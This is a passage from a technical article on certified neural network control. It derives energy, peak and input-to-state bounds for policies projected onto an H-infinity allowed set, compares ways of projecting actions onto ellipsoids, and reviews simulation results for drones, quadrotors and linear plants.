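If the set matters more than the linear policy, one way to widen the set is to solve the LMI for a stricter specification than the real one, then build the set from the real one. With alpha = 1 in the LMI, the smallest valid P for the scalar plant is 4.31. Returning to alpha = 0.1 leaves a slack of 0.9P, about 3.88, and the allowed gains run from 2.34 to 6.28. The LQR policy is inside this range, with room on both sides. The same method works with several states, where the slack matrix N is at least 0.9P, so the set has some width at every nonzero state. Tightening gamma instead is less reliable, because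 it adds slack only at states where the disturbance can affect V.

Another way to choose P is to name policies that the set must contain. For a fixed K, the inequality becomes linear in P after one Schur complement, with no change of variables. In the scalar plant, requiring the set to contain the LQR policy limits P to between 3.89 and 7.03, far below P = 14.1. We can require several policies at once if one P can certify them all. Because the allowed set is convex, it then also contains every blend of their actions, even if the proportions change from state to state. This suits a network that should act gently near zero and firmly far from it. The method fails if one of the named policies violates the specification, as LQR may well do on other plants.

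Neither method finds the best P, because the best P depends on the policy that training will eventually produce. Safe reinforcement learning has a similar circular problem when the constraint is a limit on accumulated cost. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that the policies consistent with a given Lyapunov function need not include an optimal one. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) adds that constructing a Lyapunov function consistent with an optimal policy generally requires already knowing that policy. The 2019 paper works iteratively, using the latest safe policy to construct the next Lyapunov function.

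Here, one could similarly alternate between training the policy and finding a P that suits it. P can change freely between training runs but not during operation, because switching to a new P may raise V with no disturbance to account for the rise. In the scalar plant, switching from P = 10 to P = 4 is harmless, but switching back adds 6x² to the stored energy. With sigma held fixed, a switch is safe whenever the new x'Px is no larger than the old one.

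### Letting P depend on the state

A more ambitious remedy is to replace the constant matrix with a function P(x). *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) jointly learns the controller and a matrix that varies with the state and the plant's parameters. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) starts from the quadratic storage function given by the LMI, adds a neural term, and trains both the matrix and the added term.

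*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026), which deals with robot arms, is the closest work to the projection method. A network outputs a triangular matrix L(x), and P(x) is LL' plus a small multiple of the identity, so P(x) is positive definite whatever the network's weights. The condition is dV/dt + alpha V ≤ 0, which doesn't limit the L2 gain or penalize control effort. The allowed torques therefore fill a half-space, and a one-line formula projects onto it.

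Keeping the set non-empty is harder with P(x) than with a constant P. With a constant P, solving one LMI before the controller runs is enough to check every state. With P(x), the derivative of V has an extra term from the change in P, and there is no such test. Cirrincione and Fagiolini show that the set can be empty at states where the torque has no effect on V. At those states, which typically form a large surface rather than an isolated point, the arm's own motion must lower V fast enough. They check this condition on data and adjust alpha during training, which is weaker than a proof for every state.

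The extra freedom helped in their simulations. On a two-joint arm, tracking error fell by 41 per cent with ordinary friction and 24 per cent with severe friction, and they attributed most of the gain to the learned certificate after comparing variants. They also tested the method on a seven-joint arm and identified the certificate's warm start as a failure mode. These results concern tracking under a decay condition, so they don't show how much a state-dependent P would help under an H-infinity limit.

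## What is guaranteed when disturbances act

When every applied action lies in the allowed set C(x), the dissipation condition holds at every moment, whatever the disturbance does. Integrating this condition over time gives bounds on the output and the state. These bounds assume that the linear model is exact and the controller updates its action continuously.

### The energy bound

Integrating the dissipation condition from time 0 to time T gives

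V(x(T)) - V(x(0)) + alpha ∫V dt + sigma ∫(x'Qx + u'Ru) dt ≤ sigma gamma² ∫|w|² dt

The terms V(x(T)) and alpha ∫V dt are never negative, so the inequality still holds without them. Dividing by sigma leaves

∫(x'Qx + u'Ru) dt ≤ gamma² ∫|w|² dt + V(x(0))/sigma

The output energy is at most gamma² times the disturbance energy, plus a term that depends on the starting state. If the plant starts from rest, this term is zero and the inequality is the L2 gain limit.

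Donti and colleagues integrate to infinity, but integrating to a finite time T also covers disturbances that never end. Dividing by T then shows that the long-run average of x'Qx + u'Ru is at most gamma² times the long-run average of |w|².

When the scalar plant starts at x = 1, its output energy is at most 4 plus four times the disturbance energy. If a constant disturbance w = 1 acts while the policy uses the weakest gain in the wedge, u = -2.39x, the state settles at 0.72 and the action at -1.72. Output energy then accumulates at a rate of 3.48, below the permitted rate of 4.

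Setting w = 0 in the dissipation condition gives the other half of the specification:

dV/dt ≤ -alpha V - sigma (x'Qx + u'Ru) ≤ -alpha V

V then decays at least as fast as e^(-alpha t), so the system is exponentially stable. The state can still move away from zero at first, because V weights some directions more heavily than others. If the largest eigenvalue of P is 100 times the smallest, the distance from zero can grow up to tenfold before it shrinks.

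The certified rate can also be far below the actual one. With alpha = 0.1, the scalar state is certified to decay at least as fast as e^(-0.05t), but under every policy in the wedge it decays at least as fast as e^(-1.39t). Most of the difference comes from discarding the cost terms in the last step.

### Why the network's weights do not matter

The proof requires only that the policy's applied actions lie in C(x), so it holds for any network, trained or not. The weights may change while the plant is running, because V depends only on the state and doesn't jump when the weights change. The network may also take in past states, the time of day or a weather forecast. Many training algorithms add random noise to the actions to explore, and the proof still holds if the noise is added before the projection.

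The disturbance may also depend on the state, past actions or the network's weights, so the limits hold even against an adversary who knows the policy exactly.

Putting a Lyapunov condition into the training cost gives a weaker guarantee. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) studies a cost that penalises the policy whenever the Lyapunov function V fails to fall at a chosen rate. It proves that the policy minimising this cost is exponentially stable near the target state, assuming such a policy exists and the closed loop is sufficiently smooth. Training only approximates that policy, so the theorem does not cover the network during training or, strictly, after it.

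However, the softer condition has the advantage that the network may let V rise for a while if this leads to better results later. A projection onto C(x) permits a rise only when a disturbance accounts for it. Olkin and colleagues also used such a cost to train a humanoid robot to walk.

### Disturbances that never stop

A limit on total energy says little about the state at a particular time. For that, we can drop the cost terms from the dissipation condition and keep the decay term:

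dV/dt ≤ -alpha V + sigma gamma² |w|²

Solving this inequality gives

V(x(T)) ≤ e^(-alpha T) V(x(0)) + sigma gamma² ∫ e^(-alpha (T - t)) |w(t)|² dt

where the integral runs from 0 to T. Each past disturbance contributes to the limit on V, and its contribution fades at the rate alpha.

Suppose that the disturbance may last forever but never exceeds a size wmax. The integral is then at most wmax²/alpha, and

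V(x(t)) ≤ e^(-alpha t) V(x(0)) + (sigma gamma²/alpha) wmax²

The effect of the starting state disappears over time, leaving a term proportional to the square of the largest disturbance. This kind of bound makes the closed loop input-to-state stable, a property that *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) traces to Sontag's 1989 work. Input-to-state stability requires the state to stay below the sum of two terms, one that fades with time and one that grows with the size of the disturbance.

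In the scalar plant the long-run limit is 4x² ≤ 40 wmax², or |x| ≤ 3.16 wmax. This is very loose because the small alpha appears in the denominator. Keeping the cost terms tightens it considerably. The state cost adds x² to the decay term, and since every allowed action is at least 2.39|x| in size, control effort adds at least another 5.70x². Together with the decay term of 0.4x², this gives

dV/dt ≤ -7.10x² + 4 wmax²

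V must fall whenever |x| exceeds 0.75 wmax, so the state cannot stay above that level. The table shows what each term contributes.

| Terms kept | Long-run limit on the size of x |
|---|---|
| Decay only | 3.16 wmax |
| Decay and state cost | 1.69 wmax |
| Decay, state cost and control effort | 0.75 wmax |
| Exact value for u = -2.39x | 0.72 wmax |

The exact value in the last row is also the worst for any policy in the wedge, because every other allowed action pushes the state back at least as hard. The dissipation condition therefore gives nearly the right answer here if we don't discard most of it.

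With several states, the state cost helps in the same way if Q is positive definite. We can then replace alpha in the bound with alpha + sigma q, where q is the largest number for which x'Qx ≥ q x'Px at every state. Control effort is harder to use because it can be zero at states where the allowed set contains the zero action, and there may be such states. Raising alpha in the specification would also tighten the crude bound, but it would shrink the allowed set. With P = 4, raising alpha to 0.5 lowers the limit from 3.16 wmax to 1.41 wmax.

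### The highest value that V can reach

Some disturbances have no useful maximum size but a limited total energy. Since the fading factor inside the integral is never above 1, the same inequality gives

V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)) + sigma gamma² ∫|w|² dt

where the integral is the disturbance energy up to time T. For the scalar plant starting from rest, this means that |x| never exceeds the square root of that energy. The true worst case under u = -2.39x is 0.60 times the square root.

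This peak bound covers disturbances that the previous one cannot. For instance, the pulses in the background section grow taller without limit, so they have no wmax. But they also become too short to move the state of the scalar plant far. Their total energy is about 1.64, so the state stays below 1.28.

The bound can also show that the state stays within limits. Suppose the scalar plant must keep |x| ≤ 2 and starts at x = 1. V is 4 at the start and 16 at the limit, and each unit of disturbance energy can add at most 4 to it. The plant is therefore safe against any disturbance with energy up to 3. With several states, the designer finds the largest c for which the ellipsoid x'Px ≤ c lies within the limits, and compares c with the peak bound. In two of their experiments, Donti and colleagues use such an ellipsoid to keep the state in the region where their linear model is valid.

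### What does not follow

The projection does not guarantee that the plant comes to rest while a disturbance continues. The only action it allows at x = 0 is zero, so any disturbance that acts on the state pushes it away from there. In the scalar plant, if the state settles under a constant disturbance w, it settles between 0.22w and 0.72w, depending on the policy. Classical controllers remove such an offset by acting on the error accumulated over time. A projected policy can do the same only if the designer includes the accumulated error in the state before solving for P.

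Donti and colleagues caution that convergence to rest may be impossible to guarantee in the H-infinity setting. Because alpha is positive, this caution applies only to disturbances with infinite total energy. If the total energy is finite, the energy remaining after a late enough time is arbitrarily small, and the effect of earlier disturbances fades. V therefore tends to zero, and the plant returns to rest.

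The specification alone does not keep the state within limits either, because the allowed set does not account for constraints such as a wall beside a robot or a maximum voltage. The peak bound helps when the permitted region contains a large enough ellipsoid around x = 0 and the designer knows a limit on the disturbance energy. It helps little when an obstacle lies close to the target state or on the way to it.

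The guarantee also provides little information about average cost. Without disturbances, the highest-cost policy in the scalar plant's wedge, u = -5.61x, has a cost of 3.52 x(0)², which is within the limit of 4 x(0)² but 46 per cent higher than LQR's. An untrained network might do about this badly, and only training can reduce the cost.

The projection also doesn't make the worst case better than that of a linear policy. Gamma bounds the gain of both, though either gain may be well below it. In the scalar plant, the central policy u = -4x has a gain of 1.37, while u = -2.39x has a gain of 1.87. A network that learns to save control effort by moving towards the weak edge of the wedge is less robust than the central policy. Its gain can't exceed 1.87, because a second storage function, with P = 4.83, certifies that bound for every policy in the wedge.

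The loss was larger in the simulated power grid experiment, where Donti and colleagues limited the disturbance by a function of the state and action instead of by its energy, and chose it to do as much damage as possible. The robust linear policy had a loss of 0.99, while the two projected networks had losses of 7.68 and 8.91. All three stayed stable, as guaranteed, but an operator who cares mainly about worst-case performance would prefer the linear policy.

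### Whether a trajectory exists

All these bounds come from following V along a trajectory, so they assume that the plant equation has a solution under the projected policy. This is usually easy to show for a linear policy, but a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every state can be less regular.

The plant equation is usually guaranteed to have exactly one solution from each starting state by requiring the policy to be Lipschitz, meaning that the change in the action is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) collects results on when such controllers meet this condition and what happens when they do not. In one example, which is itself a projection, the controller chooses the action u nearest to 2 that satisfies xu ≤ 0 at each state x. The action is 2 for x ≤ 0 and 0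 for x > 0, so it jumps at x = 0.

The cause is that no action satisfies the constraint strictly at x = 0. Many regularity theorems require such an action to exist (Slater's condition). The allowed set C(x) also fails this condition at x = 0, because C(0) contains only the zero action. These theorems therefore do not cover the state the controller is supposed to reach.

*Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity* (Agrawal, Lee and Panagou, 2025) proves that projecting a proposed action onto a ball that varies with the state gives a Lipschitz action if the proposal, the centre and the radius are all Lipschitz, even where the radius is zero. When R is a multiple of the identity, C(x) is such a ball. Its centre is linear in x, and its radius is proportional to √(x'Nx), the length of N^(1/2)x, so both are Lipschitz. Networks with the usual activation functions are also Lipschitz,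 so the projected policy is too.

The constant in the theorem is the sum of the network's constant, twice the centre's constant and the radius's constant. For the scalar plant, this adds 8 + 1.61 to the network's constant. The projection there only clips the proposal to an interval, and a direct calculation gives a smaller constant, the larger of the network's constant and 5.61.

If the weights in R differ, C(x) is an ellipsoid, but it still only shifts and scales as the state changes. Let r_min and r_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of R. If the centre and the proposal stay fixed, a small change in √(x'Nx) moves the nearest point by at most (r_max/r_min)/√(sigma r_min) times that change. The projected policy is therefore still Lipschitz, although very unequal weights can make it more sensitive to the state.

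A continuous policy is enough for the guarantee. *Exponential Stability of Parametric Optimization-Based Controllers via Lur'e Contractivity* (2024) notes that a linear plant with a continuous controller has a solution up to some positive time. The solution can end only if the state grows without limit, and the peak bound rules that out in any finite time when the disturbance energy up to then is finite. The solution may not be unique. Mestres and colleagues construct a closed loop with a continuous controller in which two trajectories leave the same starting state. This would not weaken the guarantee for the projected policy, because every trajectory satisfies the dissipation condition and hence all the bounds.

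A network that switches abruptly, for instance from full thrust in one direction to full thrust in the other, can make the projected policy discontinuous. The plant equation may then have no solution in the ordinary sense. Engineers instead use Filippov solutions, in which the velocity at a jump may be any average of the velocities just around it. These exist if the policy satisfies a mild technical condition and stays bounded near every state. The projection ensures boundedness, because C(x) contains no action larger than a fixed multiple of |x|. The bounds also hold for Filippov solutions, because each action being averaged satisfies the dissipation condition, and averaging the inequalities gives the same condition for the averaged velocity and the averaged control effort.

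Adding a second constraint, for example to avoid an obstacle, can destroy this regularity. Mestres and colleagues discuss a problem, devised by Robinson in 1982, whose solution is continuous but not Lipschitz, even though the objective is smooth and some action always strictly satisfies the four smooth linear constraints. According to *Feasibility and Regularity Analysis of Safe Stabilizing Controllers under Uncertainty* (2023), for a controller that combines stability and safety constraints to be Lipschitz, the gradients of the active constraints must also be linearly independent. A single ellipsoid with some width always meets this condition, but an ellipsoid cut by an obstacle constraint may not.

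Agrawal and colleagues avoid the problem for sets with flat sides. They find a Lipschitz policy that satisfies all the constraints, then project onto the largest ball around its action that fits inside the set. The resulting controller is Lipschitz and has a closed form, but it excludes allowed actions outside the ball. The safe policy at the centre is difficult to find in general, but for the H-infinity set alone, the central action already serves as that policy.

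## Projecting the action and training through the projection

The bounds hold for any policy whose applied actions lie in the allowed set C(x), so the guarantee doesn't depend on which allowed action replaces a forbidden one. The choice does affect control performance, computing time and what the network can learn. Donti and colleagues replace a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. When the allowed set is an ellipsoid, finding that action requires solving one equation with one unknown.

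### The nearest point of an ellipsoid

Let a be the proposed action, and write the ellipsoid as (u - c)'E(u - c) ≤ 1. If a satisfies this inequality, the projection returns it unchanged. Otherwise the nearest point u lies on the boundary, and the line from u to a meets the boundary at a right angle, since otherwise sliding u along the boundary would bring it closer to a. The vector E(u - c) is perpendicular to the boundary at u, so

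a - u = lambda E(u - c)

for some positive number lambda. Solving for u gives

u = c + (I + lambda E)⁻¹(a - c)

The requirement that u lie on the boundary determines lambda. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of E, and d₁, d₂ and so on the components of a - c along the ellipsoid's axes. Then lambda solves

e₁d₁²/(1 + lambda e₁)² + e₂d₂²/(1 + lambda e₂)² + ... = 1

The left side is above 1 at lambda = 0, because a is outside the ellipsoid, and it falls steadily towards zero as lambda grows, so there is exactly one solution.

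If E is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, c = 0 and a = (2, 1), the equation becomes 4/(1 + lambda)² + 4/(1 + 4 lambda)² = 1. The solution is lambda ≈ 1.143, which gives a nearest point of about (0.933, 0.179) and a correction of length about 1.346.

Newton's method, started from lambda = 0, reaches this solution in six steps. Its earlier values of lambda are all too small and give points outside the ellipsoid. Bisection is safer because it keeps a lower and an upper limit for lambda, and the upper limit always gives an allowed action, however early the search stops.

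For the H-infinity set, E = sigma R/(x'Nx). Setting nu = lambda/(x'Nx) avoids dividing by the slack, which may be zero:

u = c + (I + nu sigma R)⁻¹(a - c), with nu chosen so that (u - c)' sigma R (u - c) = x'Nx

Since R is constant, the engineer can compute its eigenvectors in advance, and each projection then needs only a change of coordinates and a search for nu. If all the weights in R are equal, the search is unnecessary because the projection shortens a - c to the radius of a ball. In the scalar plant at x = 1, projecting the proposal -1 gives nu = 0.86 and the same result as before, -2.39.

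### Cheaper maps into the set

Shrinking the proposal towards the centre until it reaches the boundary takes no search at all:

u = c + (a - c)/√((a - c)'E(a - c))

In the example, shrinking the proposal gives (0.707, 0.354), which is allowed and takes less computation, but the correction is 7 per cent longer than moving to the nearest point. The difference can be much larger in a thin ellipsoid. If the second eigenvalue is 100 instead of 4 and the proposal is (0.9, 0.2), the nearest point is (0.873, 0.049), while shrinking gives (0.410, 0.091). The shrinking correction is more than three times as long, and it more than halves the first component, which contributed little to the violation.

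Which correction is better depends on how we measure distance. Euclidean distance treats all action components alike, even if R weights them differently. If we weight the correction by R, the ellipsoid becomes a ball in the new coordinates, and shrinking towards the centre gives the nearest point. In the two-actuator plant from the section on the allowed set, R weights effort on the second actuator four times as heavily. If the network proposes zero action at x = 1, the Euclidean projection returns (-1.50, -0.71), with a control effort u'Ru of 4.24. Shrinking returns (-1.70, -0.43), with an effort of 3.62, because it uses the second actuator less.

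Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, use another closed formula to keep learned models of chaotic systems, such as turbulent flow, from predicting ever larger values. They multiply the unit vector from the centre towards the proposal by a fixed matrix that maps the unit sphere onto the ellipsoid's surface. The table compares the three maps for the proposal (2, 1).

| Map | Result | Length of correction |
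|---|---|---|
| Nearest point | (0.933, 0.179) | 1.346 |
| Tang and colleagues' map | (0.894, 0.224) | 1.351 |
| Shrinking towards the centre | (0.707, 0.354) | 1.446 |

The map of Tang and colleagues comes close to the nearest point here, but it also moves proposals that are already on the boundary. A proposal just outside the ellipsoid at (0.707, 0.354) would jump by 0.23, while one just inside would not move. To remove the jump, they blend the mapped and unmapped points smoothly, but the blend can overshoot the boundary slightly. They prove that, with their settings, the overshoot is limited to just under 1 per cent of the permitted value of the quadratic form. A controller that used this map would have to aim for a slightly smaller ellipsoid.

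### Solvers that can stop outside the set

Donti and colleagues compute the projection with an iterative solver instead of solving the scalar equation. They wrote the solver for second-order cone constraints, a broader class that also covers their norm-bounded plant model. A second-order cone consists of the pairs (v, t) with |v| ≤ t. The ellipsoid constraint |Ãu + b̃| ≤ 1 requires the pair (Ãu + b̃, 1) to lie in this cone.

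Their solver works on the dual problem, whose unknown is a pair (q, t) that must lie in the same cone. Each pair corresponds to the action u = a + Ã'q, so q determines the correction. Each iteration extrapolates the previous change in (q, t) for acceleration, takes a gradient step on the dual problem, and projects the result back onto the cone using a known formula. The iterations converge to the exact projection.

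Before the solver converges, the pair lies in the cone, but the action may lie outside the ellipsoid. If the solver starts from q = 0, its first action is the uncorrected proposal. In the example with a = (2, 1), the first iteration gives (1.84, 0.68) and the second (1.70, 0.51), both far outside the ellipsoid. A controller that runs out of time would apply such an action without any guarantee. Even a well-converged answer can exceed the boundary by a small numerical error. Shrinking the solver's answer towards the centre whenever it lies outside fixes both problems and takes very little computation.

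*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin et al., 2025), a more general solver, has the same limitation. It projects onto many kinds of convex sets, including intersections of cones, boxes and linear constraints. It splits the set into two simpler sets that are easy to project onto, then alternates between them using Douglas-Rachford splitting. After a finite number of iterations, the output satisfies the linear equations exactly but may slightly violate the inequalities. More iterations can make the violation as small as desired. This method is unnecessary for a single ellipsoid but becomes useful if the action must also satisfy other constraints.

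### A layer that never leaves the ellipsoid

Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, approach the nearest point from the inside. Their layer starts at the centre c and takes a fixed number of steps, each of which ends at an allowed action. With g(u) = (u - c)'E(u - c), each step moves downhill on the function

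½|u - a|² + (m/k) g(u)^k

where m is a positive weight and k a whole number. A step of length h is

u_next = u - h[u - a + 2m g(u)^(k-1) E(u - c)]

The term u - a pulls the action towards the proposal, and the last term pushes it back towards the centre. g(u) is below 1 inside the ellipsoid, so for large k the push is negligible except near the boundary. The layer raises k by one at each step, so the function's lowest point moves towards the nearest allowed action.

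Two conditions keep every step inside:

m ≥ (√g(a) - 1)/(2 e_min) and h ≤ 1/(1 + (4k - 2) m e_max)

Here e_min and e_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of E, and m can be zero if the proposal is already allowed. To see why the first condition works, change coordinates so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1. A step from the boundary then ends at a distance from the centre of at most

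1 - h(1 + 2m e_min - √g(a))

Under the first condition, the bracket is not negative, so the step cannot end outside. The second condition limits the step length so that the same argument applies to every starting point in the ball.

Findeisen and colleagues also bound the remaining error. Let D be a bound on the squared distance to the exact projection. It starts at 1/e_min, and each step changes it to

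D_next = qD + (1 - q)m/k, with q = (1 - h)/(1 + h)

The formula does not involve the intermediate actions, so the controller can calculate how many steps it needs before taking any of them.

The layer is accurate when the proposal is only slightly outside the allowed set. If the network proposes (0.721, 0.361) in the example, √g(a) is 1.02. After ten steps the layer returns (0.710, 0.340), which is 0.010 from the nearest allowed action to the proposal, and the certified bound is 0.033. For the proposal (2, 1), √g(a) is 2.83, and after ten steps the layer returns (0.487, 0.239). That action is allowed but is 0.45 from the nearest one to the proposal, with a bound of 0.89.

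More steps hardly help in the second case. The convergence rate depends on the number

kappa = (√g(a) - 1) e_max/e_min

when the layer uses the smallest permitted m and the longest permitted steps. The bound on the squared error falls like 1/n after n steps if kappa is below 1, but only like n^(-1/kappa) if kappa is above 1. For (2, 1), kappa is 7.3. In the H-infinity set, e_max/e_min is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of R, so very unequal weights slow the layer down. If all the weights are equal, the first step already gives the exact projection.

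As the plant settles, the set shrinks, and √g(a) grows for a proposal a fixed distance outside it. The steps then become very short, and the layer returns an action near the centre. This matters little, because every point in a small set is close to the point nearest the proposal.

Findeisen and colleagues tested proposals from a trained drone policy and found about 740 outside the set, with a median √g(a) of about 1.02. Increasing the number of steps from one to ten reduced the mean error from about 1.4 to 0.1 m/s². For proposals that they placed at √g(a) = 1.5, the error fell slowly even over 100 steps. They also tried fixing m and h in advance for the policy's full output range instead of adapting them to each proposal, but this made the layer so conservative that every flight ran out of time.

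When there are only a few actions, a bisection that returns the upper limit for lambda is also safe whenever it is stopped, and it converges much faster for distant proposals. The advantage of the polynomial layer is that, once the coefficients are set, it uses only additions and multiplications in a fixed order, which suits simple hardware. Computing a complete command, including the network, ten steps and the error bound, took 22 microseconds on a laptop processor.

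### Which gradients reach the network

During training, the derivative of the cost has to pass back through the projection, from the applied action to the proposal. If the proposal is strictly inside the set, the projection does not change the derivative.

For a proposal outside the set, we can differentiate the two conditions that determine u and lambda, without differentiating the search that found them. This is implicit differentiation. With H = (I + lambda E)⁻¹ and n = E(u - c), a small change in the proposal changes the applied action by that change multiplied by the matrix

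J = H - Hnn'H/(n'Hn)

The vector n is normal to the boundary at u, and Jn = 0, so moving the proposal straight outwards does not change the applied action. Because J is symmetric, it also removes the normal component of the cost's gradient during backpropagation. It only shrinks the component along the boundary. In the example with a = (2, 1), moving the proposal along the boundary moves the applied action only 23 per cent as far.

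Losing the normal component hinders training when a better action lies inside the set, but not when the cost would fall by moving the action outwards, which the specification forbids. In the scalar plant at x = 1, the projection maps a proposal of -1 to an applied action of -2.39. Suppose that -3 would be better. A slightly stronger proposal, such as -1.1, still maps to -2.39, so the derivative is zero and training does not strengthen the action. A plant with one action has no direction along the boundary, so the projection blocks the whole gradient.

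An auxiliary loss can restore the missing direction. Findeisen and colleagues train their network to imitate an expert, and their loss is

|applied action - expert action|² + 0.1 |proposed action - expert action|²

The second term bypasses the projection and pulls the proposal itself towards the expert's action. Reinforcement learning has no expert, but a penalty on the squared distance between the proposed and applied actions would serve the same purpose. Its gradient is normal to the boundary of the action set and pulls the proposal back to that boundary. Once the proposal is inside the set, only the ordinary gradient acts on it.

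The derivative must also account for the allowed set changing with the state. In the scalar plant, an action at the weak edge of the wedge is u = -2.39x whatever the network proposes, but it still depends on x, so an earlier action that changed the present state also affects the present action. Donti and colleagues compute derivatives with respect to the ellipsoid's data as well as the proposal. They differentiate the condition that another iteration of their solver would change nothing, which requires solving one linear system per projection. Memory use does not grow with the number of iterations, whereas it would if they stored and differentiated every one.

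Grontas and colleagues also use implicit differentiation, but solve the linear system approximately because it can be large or singular. Both methods assume that the solver has converged. Findeisen and colleagues instead differentiate through the layer's steps, so they compute the gradient of the action the layer returns, even when that action is not the nearest point.

### The proposal and the training algorithm

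Donti and colleagues use the proposal

a = Kx + network(x)

where Kx is the robust linear policy found with P, which always lies in the allowed set. If the network's output is small at first, training starts close to this policy and looks for improvements from there.

However, Kx may lie on the boundary of the set, as u = -3.21x does in the scalar plant when P = 14.1. Any network output that weakens the action then puts the proposal outside the set, where the gradient vanishes. Starting from the central action instead of Kx would leave room to adjust the action in every direction. But it would also change the initial policy, in this case to a much stronger one that uses more control effort, so choosing a better P would help more.

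With the projection, the network can still approximate any continuous policy whose actions are allowed. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so if the network's output is within 0.01 of an allowed policy at every state, the projected output is too. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a projection layer with linear constraints. However, vanishing gradients can keep training from finding the best allowed policy.

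Donti and colleagues train the projected policy in two ways. The first, a model-based planner, assumes that the plant's true dynamics are known. It simulates trajectories, sums the cost and differentiates the total through every simulated state, action and projection. The second, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), does not need the true dynamics. It tries randomly varied actions and, in small steps, makes those that led to lower costs more likely. Building the allowed set still requires the model and disturbance limits in the specification.

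The guarantee covers this random variation only if it is added before the projection. In the scalar plant, if the projected action is on the edge of the interval, noise added afterwards pushes it outside about half the time, however small the noise is.

The order also matters for the learning algorithm. PPO compares how likely an action is under the old and new weights. Projection maps many proposals to the same action on the boundary, so the applied action has no ordinary probability density. The simplest remedy is to use the probability of the proposal and treat the projection as part of the plant, so that PPO doesn't need the projection's derivative. The noise can also help with the vanishing gradient, because some of the noisy proposals may fall inside the set and show that actions there perform better.

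Yun and colleagues also follow this order, although they train with a different algorithm. They draw a random proposal, project it, and store only the projected action in the training data. The part of their system that estimates future rewards also evaluates projected actions. This avoids crediting a forbidden proposal with the result of a different action.

### Training with the projection or adding it afterwards

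An engineer could train the network without the projection and add it only at deployment. The guarantee would be the same, and training would be simpler and faster. But the network would have learned to choose the best unconstrained action, and the allowed action nearest to it may not be the best allowed action.

Grontas and colleagues give an example in which the output y must not exceed x. Without the constraint, the best output is x + 2, and projecting it gives x. But the best allowed output is x - 2, which a network can find only if it trains with the constraint. They also tested networks on a benchmark of optimisation problems with 100 variables. After about eight seconds of training with the projection, one network's answers were on average 0.2 per cent worse than a conventional solver's. Another network, trained with penalties for violations and projected only afterwards, was 2.2 per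 cent worse, and longer training did not improve it.

Yun and colleagues found a similar effect in control. Their simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. Adding the projection only after training kept every flight below the ceiling, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse than when the projection was used during both training and flight. Removing the projection from the policy that had trained with it made every flight unsafe, because that policy had come to depend on the correction.

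The results of Findeisen and colleagues' drone test are more mixed. A simulated drone flies through narrow mazes, using a laser scanner to measure distances to the walls. Its network learns by imitating model predictive control, a method that plans several seconds ahead and replans at every step. The network does not have the map that this controller uses. At each moment, the drone's acceleration must lie in an ellipse derived from a barrier condition, which keeps the drone's next position and velocity within a mapped region of free space. Because this is not an H-infinity condition, the test covers the projection and its training but not the L2 gain.

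They trained one network through the layer and another without it, on three amounts of data. They then tested each network with and without the layer in six unseen mazes, from six starting states and with three training seeds, so each table entry covers 108 flights.

| Training examples | Trained with the layer, layer active | Trained without it, layer added | Trained with the layer, layer removed | Trained without it, no layer |
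|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 78 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 54 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 72 | 102 |

Each entry is the number of flights that reached the goal. No drone touched a wall while the layer was active, however the network was trained. Only six flights touched a wall, all by the network trained with the layer on 10,000 examples and then flown without it. All other unsuccessful flights ran out of time.

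With the least data, training through the layer raised arrivals from 60 to 102. With more data, arrivals were lower with it than without it, at 90 against 102 and then 96 against 102. These later differences are small, given that each training seed accounts for 36 flights. The first is harder to attribute to variation between seeds, and Findeisen and colleagues traced one of the failures behind it. A drone whose network had trained without the layer stopped before a bend. Since neither the scan nor the next waypoint changed, the network repeated the same proposal, and the layer turned it into zero acceleration every time. The network trained with the layer proposed a similar forward acceleration there but a different sideways one. Because the ellipse links the two components, the correction left enough forward acceleration to keep the drone moving.

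Adding the layer can therefore reduce performance even where it prevents no accidents. With 10,000 examples, the network trained without the layer reached the goal 90 times on its own and 60 times with the layer added, and it hit no walls in either case. In a larger test on 72 further mazes, the same network hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights without the layer. Adding the layer prevented all 18 collisions, but the network again reached the goal less often.

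The benefit of training through the layer may have disappeared with more data because the network learned by copying an expert whose accelerations already lay in the ellipses. A network that copied the expert well would need little correction, whether or not it had trained with the layer. The quadrotor's reward instead favoured a path above the ceiling, so the quadrotor learned to go there when trained without the projection. The H-infinity method is closer to the quadrotor's case, because its network minimises a cost instead of copying allowed actions. Donti and colleagues train with the projection from the start and do not compare this with adding it afterwards.

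## What the experiments found

Donti and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation in 2020. They tested the H-infinity version of the projection and a version for norm-bounded models, in which an unknown term may grow with the state and the action. In both settings, the projected networks had a lower average loss than the robust linear policy. Only the norm-bounded tests show that the guarantee prevents failures.

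### Random linear plants and a fading disturbance

The H-infinity experiment uses linear plants with five states, three actions and two disturbances. Donti and colleagues drew the entries of A, B, G and the square roots of Q and R from normal distributions. Each episode starts from a random state and lasts two seconds, divided into 200 steps.

In ordinary episodes, the disturbance comes from a neural network with random weights. They scaled its output to stay within a limit that fades over time:

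|w(t)| ≤ 20 f(2t/T)

where f is the standard normal density and T is two seconds. The limit falls from about 8.0 at the start to 1.1 at the end. It allows a total disturbance energy of about 56, of which 85 per cent falls in the first second.

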